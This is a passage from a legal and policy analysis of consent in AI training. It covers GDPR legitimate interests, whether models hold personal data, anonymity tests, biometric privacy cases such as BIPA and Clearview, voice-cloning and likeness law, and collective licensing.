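Ana will probably not hear about any of this. In another of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects 20 years of posts without names from forums and social media. Contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, so a notice on the developer's website is enough. A developer that collected posts from the last two years in a closed group of 5,000 named members would have to tell each member.

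### Meta's form and OpenAI's fine

In spring 2025 Meta told its European users that from 27 May it would train AI on the public posts and comments of adults on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and offered a form for objections. A German consumer association asked for an urgent injunction, and the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. They also gave weight to the posts already being public, to Meta's plan to remove details such as full names and email addresses, and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. Because the court examined the case quickly, as urgent cases allow, its decision carries less authority than a ruling after a full trial.

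Meta said it would honour every objection form it received, which went further than the law requires. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the organisation must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Only an objection to direct marketing is unconditional. But Meta also said it might still use information about people who had objected, for instance if somebody else publicly shared a photo of them.

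An objection under Article 21 has one advantage over a copyright reservation in robots.txt, because Ana can make it to any developer without owning the site. The EDPB suggests that developers keep opt-out lists where people can identify their accounts before collection starts. She would still have to find and write to each developer, and a late objection achieves little. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right largely theoretical once a developer has trained the model.

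Regulators have had less success with penalties. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI agreed to changes that included letting people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used the chatbot. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, partly because it had trained the model on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

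### Writing AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. It would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR stating when developers may rely on legitimate interests for AI. According to a working paper of the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, the proposal included an unconditional right to object.

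The member states changed their minds twice about the new article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that they had rejected it in a draft compromise. In *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, the law firm Noerr complained that they had reduced it to a recital, an explanatory passage with little legal force. The clause was back by early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. On 21 October the Council approved it as Article 88bis, which is not yet law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position on the package, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

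The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called the vote "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The group says the law would automatically treat a company's interest in AI as overriding. That is probably too strong, since KIberblick and Rudl both report that the clause refers to the existing ground in Article 6, which includes the balancing test. But noyb's complaint about safeguards seems right. The Council's text refers to the ordinary right to object in Article 21, which people would have anyway, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional one. If the Parliament accepts the Council's version, a developer will find it easier to justify training and Ana will gain nothing new.

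### Whether a model contains personal data

If Ana asks a developer what data it holds about her, the developer can search any training data it has kept. Whether it must also examine the model depends on whether the model contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data. The model stores numbers that represent fragments of words and the relations between them, and in the commissioner's view none of these numbers relates to a particular person. Storing a model would then fall outside the GDPR, even if the developer had trained it unlawfully. People could still use their rights over the training dataset and over a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

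The EDPB rejected any general rule of this kind five months later. It held that nobody can assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, as Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains. Regulators have to judge each model individually. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data trained it or extract their data by querying it, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*.

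| Ana's request | If the model is anonymous | If the model contains her data |
|---|---|---|
| Show me what you hold | The developer searches its datasets and chat records | It must also consider what the model can reveal about her |
| Correct an error | It corrects the dataset and the chatbot's answers | She can also ask it to correct the model |
| Erase my data | It deletes her posts from the dataset | She can also ask it to remove them from the model |

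Research on memorisation supports the EDPB's position. A model that completes Ana's phone number holds information about her in any ordinary sense, even if the number is spread across billions of parameters. Hamburg's argument holds for nearly everything else she wrote. The copyright rulings on song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London also differ over whether the model had stored the works. But the EDPB's approach is harder to apply, because no one can test a model for every person in its training data. IAPP expects national regulators to reach different answers.

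Correction raises a separate problem, because a model can be wrong about someone even when its training data is right. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. The answer mixed the false claim with true details, including his home town. Deleting or correcting a document would not have helped him if no document contained the accusation. He needed a right over the output, which he would have on either regulator's view.

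The EDPB admits in the draft guidelines that erasing data from the model itself is still mostly a hope. When sensitive data appears in a model's output, it asks for better filters immediately and unlearning in the longer term. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this candour and notes that the EDPB also concedes that developers may not know what data they have collected.

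### Testing for anonymity

Anonymous data is outside the GDPR, so the test of anonymity decides whether Ana has any rights over a model. In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor set three conditions for anonymity: nobody should be able to single out a person's record, link records about the same person, or infer something about a person. It described inference as the possibility "to deduce, with significant probability, the value of an attribute" from other attributes.

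Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* that almost any useful statistic, including the finding that smoking causes cancer, fails this condition because it lets people draw conclusions about individuals. Cohen and colleagues do not think the regulators meant to prohibit scientific research.

The definition is still too strict if it allows small inferences. One common version permits a release only if it changes anyone's estimate of a person's risk by at most a tenth. An estimate of 15%, for example, could move only to between 13.5% and 16.5%. Researchers could publish only studies that roughly confirmed what people already believed.

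Cohen and colleagues propose that a release should count as relating to a person only if including that person's data made a real difference to it. This is the comparison at the centre of differential privacy, although they do not insist on that method. They also want regulators to judge the process that produced a release, because looking at the output alone can mislead. In their example, a table lists the nationality and Covid status of every member of the European Parliament:

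- One method sorts the members by name and replaces the names with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Anyone with an alphabetical list can match each row to a member.
- Another method does the same, but first shuffles members who share both a nationality and a Covid status. This seems to prevent matching.

Once the names are removed, the shuffled rows are identical, so the two methods produce the same table. A test that approves only one of them is therefore measuring something other than privacy.

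Singling out has a similar flaw. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 April" fits exactly one of them about 37% of the time, so someone who has never seen the data can isolate a record by luck. In earlier work, Cohen and Nissim suggested that a description should count as singling someone out only if it is so specific that luck could not explain the match.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026, moves a long way towards these criteria. Under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity only if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data under test, and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the population. One way to check is to remove the person's record and see whether the inference still works. In one example, a bank learns from old loans that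 people with certain traits tend not to repay, and applies this to a new applicant. The old loan data can still be anonymous, because the applicant was never in it.

The smoking study would pass this test, and so would a model's learned association between complaining about hook turns and living in Melbourne. Ana's phone number would fail if the model could produce it only because her posts were in the data.

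Differential privacy gives a numerical guarantee that holds against anyone, whatever they know, while the EDPB still asks whether the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, given the means a particular holder is reasonably likely to use. According to Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. A company that keeps a model behind a chatbot may therefore find anonymity easier to show than one that publishes the weights, since anybody can attack a published model, including criminals and foreign intelligence agencies.

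VaultGemma illustrates both differences. Its mathematical guarantee gives no useful protection to Ana's posts taken together, but a regulator might reasonably accept the model as anonymous because tests found no memorised text. No value of ε automatically satisfies the law. The legal test seems more useful for judging an actual model, though it depends on guesses about future attackers that the mathematical test avoids.

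The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026), and the EDPB may still change the text. The Commission wanted the Digital Omnibus to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have changed the question. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council decided to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation.

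### A right to reasonable inferences

In the EDPB's loan example, the old data may be anonymous, but the bank's conclusion that an applicant is a bad risk is personal data about that applicant. Someone who contributed no data therefore has no rights over the pattern, but gains some when an organisation applies it to them. Bob is in this position, because his insurer checks him more closely on the basis of his neighbours' health data.

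Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that those rights are weaker than they look. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that people seeking Dutch residence permits could see the facts about themselves in an official's legal analysis but had no right to the analysis. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, but that the scope of the right to correct depends on the exam's purpose, so candidates cannot use it to change their answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that data protection law mostly governs what goes into a decision and does little to ensure that the conclusion is fair.

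Their remedy applies to inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the source data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. Amy's employer, which had bought a prediction that she was pregnant, could probably show that the prediction was reliable, but it could not show that pregnancy was an acceptable reason to pass her over.

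The Court has since closed part of the gap. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the GDPR's restrictions on such decisions apply. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would go further by also covering inferences that a person reads before deciding. Amy could challenge an inference only if she learned that it existed, but the proposal would protect her without anyone having to consent on her behalf. It would also work the same way whether a company drew the inference from a survey, a fertility app or a foundation model.

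### Public posts in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have passed their own, and most rely on opt-out. A person can typically tell a company not to sell their data, use it for targeted advertising or profile them for important decisions, such as those about housing or credit. Many of the laws require opt-in consent for sensitive data.

Most of these laws also exempt public information, so they don't cover most training on web data. Virginia's definition of public information includes what people make public themselves and what they tell someone else who then makes it public. If Ana lived there, both her forum posts and her neighbour's post about her insurance would probably be exempt. Unlike an American developer, a European one has to justify using them.

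California has gone furthest in the other direction. Its privacy law has stated since January 2025 that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, which settles for California, in general terms, the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB. The state's attorney general had already concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose, on request, the inferences they hold about a consumer, even those drawn from public sources. But the law still exempts public information itself, so Ana would have a stronger claim to see a company's inferences about her than its copies of her public posts.

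### Who does the weighing

Where developers do not need consent, European law protects people mainly through duties that apply whether or not anyone complains. The developer must filter out phone numbers, avoid sites for children, limit memorisation and publish its sources. These measures help people whom consent cannot protect, such as the forum member who died in 2012 and the one who never heard of an objection form. The developer also weighs its interests against the effects of the whole collection, which avoids the difficulty that one person's data hardly matters.

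But the company that profits from the model does the weighing. It decides how to describe its interest, what counts as necessary and how much weight to give other people's objections, usually before any regulator looks. *The Hypocrisy of Data Governance*, by Shafiq, Figueira and colleagues, gives reason to doubt the results. It describes technology companies that identify children to target advertising at them, then deny being able to identify children when the law imposes duties. A developer that says it cannot find Ana's posts may sometimes be telling the truth, but it should have to show that it is.

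The test is also lopsided. A developer may count in its favor the benefits to third parties, such as the people who will use its chatbot, but only the interests of the people whose data it uses count against it. Ben, whom the police detain because strangers shared pictures of the same tattoo, is not one of those people when a company trains its tool, so his detention has no formal place in the test. The GDPR may protect him later, when somebody processes data about him.

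Balancing could replace consent for learning common patterns if an independent body checked it before training and heard from people like Ben. The EDPB lists publishing an impact assessment as only one of several measures a developer might take, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. Without such a check, the developer in effect decides for Ana whether to use her data.

The balancing test should give a different result when a product can single people out. The EDPB's draft gives the example of a company that gathers public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator and takes no measures to protect the recordings or prevent misuse. It concludes that such a company cannot rely on legitimate interests.

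## Faces and voices: biometric and likeness law

Once the EDPB rules out legitimate interests, a company that sells a voice generator built from scraped recordings would need another legal ground, most obviously each speaker's consent. Two bodies of law call for individual consent directly. Biometric law covers the templates software uses to recognise a face or voice, and likeness law covers imitations of a person's face or voice. Both deal with one identifiable person at a time, so individual consent suits them much better than it suits a dataset of 2 billion documents.

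### Training images, gallery and probe

A face recognition system uses pictures for three purposes:

- Training images teach the software to compare faces.
- The gallery holds templates of the people the system can recognise, usually with a name or a web link attached.
- The probe is a new picture of an unknown face, which the software compares with the gallery.

Google researchers trained a well-known system, FaceNet, in 2015 on up to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. The training program repeatedly took two pictures of one person and one of somebody else. The network turned each picture into a list of 128 numbers, and the program adjusted the parameters to make this true:

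distance(same person)² + margin < distance(different people)²

After enough training, the network places two pictures of almost anybody close together, including people it has never processed before. It has learned a pattern that holds across the population, which is that lighting and haircuts change from picture to picture while the shape of a face mostly doesn't. No single face among the 8 million used in training has much effect on that pattern.

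Suppose a template has only two numbers. A police gallery contains Ana's template, (0.60, 0.80), and Dora's, (0.96, 0.28). A street camera photographs Ana, and the software turns the picture into (0.64, 0.77). That point is 0.05 from Ana's template and 0.59 from Dora's. If the system reports any distance under 0.3 as a match, it names Ana, even if none of her pictures were in the training data.

Now suppose that the developer trained the network on Ana's holiday photos but the police have no template of her. The same camera produces the same two numbers. The nearest template, Dora's, is too far from those numbers, so the system reports no match. Training on Ana's photos has not enabled the system to identify her.

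Consent to a template governs whether a system can identify someone, but not the learning that makes identification possible. If Ana refuses to be in the gallery of stored templates and the police respect this, the system can't name her, but it can still name everyone who agreed. If she refuses only to be in the training set, the system can recognise her just as well from a template in the gallery.

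Training and gallery aren't always this separate. Many developers train a network to identify each person in the training images, which gives every person their own set of parameters in the final layer. Developers normally discard that layer after training, but it would work as a gallery if they kept it.

Foundation models blur the line further, because web pictures often have captions naming the people in them. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP, a model it had trained on captioned web images, could pick the right celebrity from a list of 100 names 59% of the time, and from 1,000 names 43% of the time. The training data had supplied a gallery of famous people without anyone building one, so a celebrity has a reason to object to training that Ana mostly lacks.

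Staying out of the gallery doesn't protect anyone from being misidentified either. If the police set their threshold too loosely, the system could report Ana as Dora.

### A signature in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Before a private company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of their retina, iris, hand or face, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last dealings with the person. The act bars companies from selling the data even if the person consents.

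These conditions come close to what critics of AI training say consent should be, because the purpose is specific, the term is limited, and silence never counts as agreement. But state and local government agencies are exempt, so the police can build a gallery without consent. The current text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, also accepts a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". European regulators would rarely regard such a release as freely given.

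A person can sue a company that violates the act for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or for actual losses if those are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people need not show any injury beyond the violation itself. The act thus treats taking a template without asking as a wrong in itself. If somebody in Illinois scanned Ana's face without asking, she would not have to prove what she lost, as she would if somebody copied her unregistered forum post.

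Fixed damages per violation can add up to absurd totals. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that every scan was a separate violation. Reginald Clay, who sued the railway company Union Pacific, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans. At $5,000 per scan, his claim could reach $7.5 million, as Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains.

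Illinois amended the act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly takes the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". The amendment also made clear that an electronic signature counts as a written release. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled in Clay's case that the limit applies to suits already pending in 2024, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The most Clay could recover for those scans fell from $7.5 million to $5,000.

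The new rule fits the theory of consent better, because a worker who never agreed to fingerprinting has one complaint, not 1,500. It may also let an employer with few staff afford to break the law. A company with millions of users still faces a large bill. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle claims over its face recognition.

### A million faces from Flickr

Everalbum and Facebook made templates to recognise people. Suits over an IBM dataset tested whether the Illinois act also covers pictures that researchers use only to study or improve face recognition.

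IBM released the Diversity in Faces dataset in January 2019 to help researchers build facial recognition systems that worked equally well for people of different ages, sexes and skin colours. It drew about a million face images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users had published them under Creative Commons licences. IBM added measurements of each face, such as the distances between its features. The photographers' licences allowed IBM to copy the pictures but did not give it the permission of the people in them, just as Ana cannot agree on behalf of the friends in her holiday photos.

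Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM, along with Amazon and Microsoft, which had obtained the dataset. IBM argued that the act exempts photographs and so must exempt measurements taken from them. In September 2020 a federal judge in Chicago rejected that argument and let the central claim go ahead. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Amazon and Microsoft because the act applies only within Illinois and too little of their work with the dataset had happened there.

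The suits could have brought Vance compensation for having his face measured without permission, and perhaps made companies more careful, but even a complete victory would have changed little about face recognition. If IBM had removed his face, the dataset would still have held almost a million others, and a system trained on it would have recognised him as easily as before.

### Zellmer, who never joined Facebook

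Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) describes what the company's Tag Suggestions feature then did:

1. It looked for faces in the photo and cropped them.
2. It centred and scaled each face.
3. It turned the face into a string of numbers, which Facebook called a face signature.
4. It compared the signature with the stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition. It then deleted the signature, whether or not it had found a match.

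Zellmer's face was a probe, and he had no template in the gallery because Facebook made templates only for users.

The trial judge dismissed Zellmer's main claim, reasoning that Facebook could not get consent from every stranger who appeared in somebody's picture. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. Because the act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, it covers people who have no relationship with the company, even if that is inconvenient. This is a rare consent law that expressly protects outsiders, though only from the use of their own faces.

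Zellmer still lost. The judges held that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying someone, and that Facebook's signatures were not. Nobody could reconstruct a face from the numbers, which existed for a fraction of a second.

The result is sensible, but the reasoning is a little too quick. A signature made in the same way did identify people who had a template, which was the feature's purpose. Zellmer's signature was harmless because Facebook had nothing to compare it with and deleted it. If Facebook had kept the signature, it could have served as his first entry in a new gallery. A better test would be whether the company has, or could readily get, a template to match.

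The ruling also makes the act less useful against AI training. A developer that turns faces into numbers, uses the numbers to adjust a model and then deletes them can argue that it never held anything that could identify anyone.

### Clearview's 60 billion pictures

Clearview AI built its face-search database without asking the people pictured. It collects pictures from public websites, makes a template of each face and stores it with a link to the source page. A customer who uploads a photo receives other pictures of the same person. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). If its software confused two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, a search of the whole collection would still return about 60 pictures of the wrong people.

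Clearview's settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, which shut private firms out of the database, also required an opt-out for Illinois residents. The company later extended the opt-out to some other states when new laws required it. To opt out, a person must send Clearview a photograph, which the company needs to find the templates it should block. If its crawlers later collect a new picture of that person, the company can recognise and exclude it only by keeping some kind of template.

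A separate class action covered everybody in the United States whose face was in the database. The Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026) describes how the parties tried to settle it. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered the class the value of a 23% stake in the company, payable if Clearview went public or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell the claim or demand 17% of the company's revenue. At Clearview's estimated value of about $225 million in January 2024, the stake was worth about $51.75 million, or about 15 cents each if shared equally among some 340 million Americans, before lawyers' fees.

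Two members of the class objected that the deal would pay people more as the invasion of their privacy expanded. The deal also placed no new limits on what Clearview could do. The Seventh Circuit found neither feature disqualifying. It noted that the company might otherwise go bankrupt, and that the objectors had not identified any statute that its current business clearly broke. So outside a few states, class members were bargaining with hardly any right to refuse what Clearview was doing.

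The judges nevertheless cancelled the approval of the settlement on 13 July 2026. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares, each resident of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The court said it could not tell whether this split was fair, because the people who would get one share had no representative of their own in the negotiations to accept the ratios on their behalf. All eight original class representatives had also refused to agree to the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others.

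A stake in the company compensates people for a gallery that already exists and keeps that gallery in use, so it does not amount to consent, even with better representation.

Europe's data protection authorities have been firmer but have achieved less than their decisions suggest. In May 2023 the Austrian authority ordered Clearview to erase one complainant's data, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). Clearview's database reportedly held over 30 billion images at the time. A year later the Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists reasons including that Clearview had no legal ground for using people's data and ignored two people who had asked what it held on them.

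French, Greek, Italian and Dutch fines against Clearview total roughly €100 million. noyb says Clearview did not challenge these decisions in court and ignores them. In October 2025 the group filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could in theory face prison if they travelled to Europe.

Clearview did contest the British case. The UK regulator fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal held the following year that the regulator had no power to do so. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) interprets the GDPR's phrase about monitoring people's behaviour broadly enough to cover automated collecting and sorting of data for possible later use, even with no human watching. On that reading, a person in Britain is being monitored once their face is in Clearview's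 database, whether or not anyone searches for it.

The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing of Clearview's appeal on 19 October 2026. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), Clearview argues, among other things, that British law does not cover its work because its customers are foreign states. Privacy International, a charity that intervened in the case, replied that only governments can claim that kind of protection.

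### A ban that nobody can waive

The EU's AI Act regulates face recognition databases like Clearview's without relying on individual consent. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that create or expand such databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

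The article contains no exception for people who agree. A company can still build a gallery from volunteers, because that involves no untargeted scraping, but it can't defend scraping the web by showing that a few million users don't mind. The Commission's guidelines add that posting pictures on social media does not amount to agreeing to be in a face recognition database, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

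A ban also protects people who can't agree or object, such as the friend's daughter in Ana's 2009 photo. The drawback is that some people might want such a database to exist. The Seventh Circuit mentions that Clearview's has helped solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused. A ban decides the question for everyone, so it needs a legislature's authority, which a company's privacy notice lacks.

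The rule is also narrow, covering untargeted scraping of faces but not voice samples or searches for pictures of particular people. It concerns galleries used to identify people more than training, though lawyers describe the boundary differently. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists collecting millions of social media photos to train face recognition models as an example of a banned practice. The guidelines exempt face databases that developers use to train or test models without identifying anyone. Together, the two documents suggest that a developer should not count on the exemption if the same pictures could also serve as a gallery.

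### Three seconds of a voice

Recognition software tries to identify a person from a voice, and cloning software does the reverse, using a sample of a person's voice to produce new speech.

Microsoft researchers described one such system, VALL-E, in 2023. They trained it on about 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people, and it learned how human speech varies in pitch, rhythm and timbre. Given a sentence and a three-second recording of someone who wasn't in the training data, it reads the sentence in that person's voice.

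A right to refuse training doesn't protect Ana from having her voice cloned. If she keeps her podcast out of the training data, the system can still learn how voices work from thousands of other speakers, and anyone can then clone her voice by uploading three seconds of an episode. That clip is about one 72-millionth as long as the training audio, but it determines whose voice the system produces. A right to refuse the clone would protect her from this.

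A cloner may not even need three seconds of audio. A user could describe a voice in words, listen to the result and adjust the description until the voice sounds like a particular singer. The request would include no recording of the singer, and no template would exist. American copyright law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording as long as they do not copy the recording itself, and the Illinois act covers only biometric data that a company has obtained. An American appeals court considered the same problem in a case about a human imitator, long before voice generators existed.

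### Bette Midler's refusal

In 1985 an advertising agency working for Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want to Dance" for a car commercial, and her agent declined. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture, but many listeners thought they were hearing Midler.

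In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that California's likeness statute did not help Midler, because the commercial used Hedwig's voice, not hers. But it found that she had a claim under the state's common law, the law that courts develop case by case. That law bars sellers from deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. "To impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity," the judges wrote. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

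The test in the decision is whether the audience heard something that sounded like a particular person, regardless of how the advertiser made the sound. A court can therefore apply it to a voice generator without finding out what was in the training data. Most claims about training fail because nobody can show what effect one contributor's material had, and this test doesn't require that proof.

The *Midler* rule, however, protects only widely known voices, so an advertiser could imitate Ana's without breaking it. The rule also covers only deliberate imitation used to sell something.

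Resemblance can also set two people's choices against each other. In May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded eerily like her own, after she had declined OpenAI's request to voice the product. OpenAI said that another actress had recorded Sky in her own natural voice, and withdrew the voice. If that account is right, one woman consented to the use of her voice and another objected to the result. Giving Johansson a veto over every similar voice would take work away from people who happen to sound like her. The element of intent in *Midler* helps distinguish an advertiser who sets out to imitate a star from an actress who uses her natural voice.

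### Newer laws on digital replicas

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended this protection beyond famous singers by giving every individual a property right in their voice as well as their name and likeness. It defines a voice as a sound that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, whether real or simulated. It also makes people liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. A website selling an unauthorized clone of one country singer's voice would fall under that rule. A general model that can imitate anyone probably would not, although its user might still be liable.

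New York has an older statute, and a recent case shows how it applies to AI. The voice actors Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, for $1,200 and $400 respectively. The buyers worked for Lovo, which sells synthetic voices. The actors say that the buyers told them the recordings were for research or internal tests, and that Lovo then offered clones of their voices to its customers under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Lehrman found out when he heard his voice on a podcast, speaking words he had never said.

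In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (July 2025), a federal judge in New York let the actors proceed with claims under the state's likeness law and for breach of contract and consumer deception. He rejected the argument that a clone that only imitates a voice infringes copyright in the original recordings. He also dismissed the claim that training on the recordings infringed copyright, because the actors had not explained how it did. The ruling came early in the case, before the judge had decided whether the actors' account was true. Still, the claims about the output survived more easily than the claim about training.

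The federal NO FAKES bill, which is still before Congress, would give everyone in the United States a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The version that senators introduced in April 2025 would let a living adult license a replica for at most ten years at a time, and only in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of its uses. An actor who agreed to audiobook narration would not have agreed to a political endorsement in the same voice.

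In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed a similar right as an amendment to the country's copyright law, aiming to have it in force by 31 March 2026. It would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body published without their consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. The protection would last until 50 years after a person's death. Unlike the *Midler* rule, it would cover Ana as fully as a film star.

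### Bryan Cranston in Sora

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 shows that a company can introduce this kind of consent after it has trained a model. OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a social app on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of their face and voice, then chose who could use the resulting "cameo", and they could withdraw permission later. For fictional characters, though, OpenAI at first expected copyright owners to opt out.

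Users soon made videos imitating people who had never recorded a cameo, including the actor Bryan Cranston. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from King's estate. On 20 October the company issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, in which it expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards, and supported the NO FAKES bill. OpenAI had already promised the owners of fictional characters controls closer to opt-in.

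OpenAI did this by changing what the product would generate, which is much easier than making the model unlearn Cranston. The model can still generate his likeness, though, and a user may find a way round the filter, a weakness that Bogen and colleagues identify in suppression generally. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on a filter, because other people can remove it.

The company also has to recognise a person before it can block videos of them. It can easily do this for Cranston, whose face is all over the web. To refuse, Ana would have to give the company a template of her face or complain after somebody had already published the video.

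### What a right over output leaves out

A right over replicas suits a technology that learns from populations because it doesn't depend on whose data the model learned from. A court can judge whether the output presents a recognisable person by looking and listening. If that person refuses consent and the company complies, the replica disappears entirely, however many other people contributed to the model. Someone asked for consent can be told how the replica will be used and for how long, and can stop future uses by withdrawing. The right therefore also protects people who have never posted a word or a picture.

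Requiring consent works badly against people who intend to break the law. A criminal who clones someone's voice to ask that person's mother for money will not seek a licence, and the existing offence of fraud deals with this more directly.

Likeness law does not protect people whom an output resembles only as a group. Suppose a developer trains a synthetic voice on recordings of 5,000 audiobook narrators, who then lose most of their work to it. If no listener would mistake the voice for any of them, the developer has not taken anyone's identity, so likeness law does not apply. Copyright similarly does not protect a writer's general style.

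There are good reasons not to extend the right that far. If narrators owned the sound of professional narration, a newcomer would need their permission to read a book aloud in the usual manner. Accents are a harder case. A company might build a "Glasgow" voice for its clients' phone lines from recordings of several hundred people in the city. Some Glaswegians might be pleased, some might find it mocking, and call-centre workers might lose their jobs to it. None of them could object that the voice is theirs, and it isn't obvious who could agree to it on behalf of the rest.

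## Collective licensing: permission and payment by group

Likeness law gives nothing to 5,000 narrators who lose their work to a synthetic voice that sounds like none of them, but narrators could still bargain as a group. Songwriters have done so since the nineteenth century. A café owner who plays music can't write to every composer, and no composer can visit every café, so both sides deal with a collecting society, an organisation that licenses works for many rightholders at once. It usually works like this:

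1. Composers join and authorise the society to license their music.
2. The society sells the café a blanket licence, which covers everything the society represents for one fee.
3. It works out whose music people played. Broadcasters send in lists, but for cafés the society mostly relies on surveys and comparable data.
4. It deducts its costs and pays its members, along with foreign societies whose members' music the café played.

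Collective licensing is well established. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from DPIIT, the Indian government department that oversees copyright, mentions an international confederation with more than 228 member societies in 111 countries.

In AI training, the main advantage of a society is that it can withhold a whole repertoire. Ana's refusal removes one document in four million, but a society that refused on behalf of every songwriter in Germany could make a music generator noticeably worse at German pop. In return, each member gives up some control over their own work, and how much depends on whether the scheme is a voluntary licence, an extended licence, a compulsory licence or a right to payment.

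### Voluntary licences

A voluntary collective licence covers only the works of owners who have joined. In the UK, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which sells licences for copying books and magazines, has been preparing one for text. CLA says the licence will cover training, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and retrieving pages to answer a question. CLA planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025, then moved the date to 2026. In March 2026 its partner organisation for publishers was still inviting them to opt in, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*.

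Serena Dederding, the agency's lawyer, told a UK parliamentary committee that the agency wants the licence because many creators cannot reach the market for direct deals. Most of those deals so far, she said, have been between larger developers and larger publishers or news organisations.

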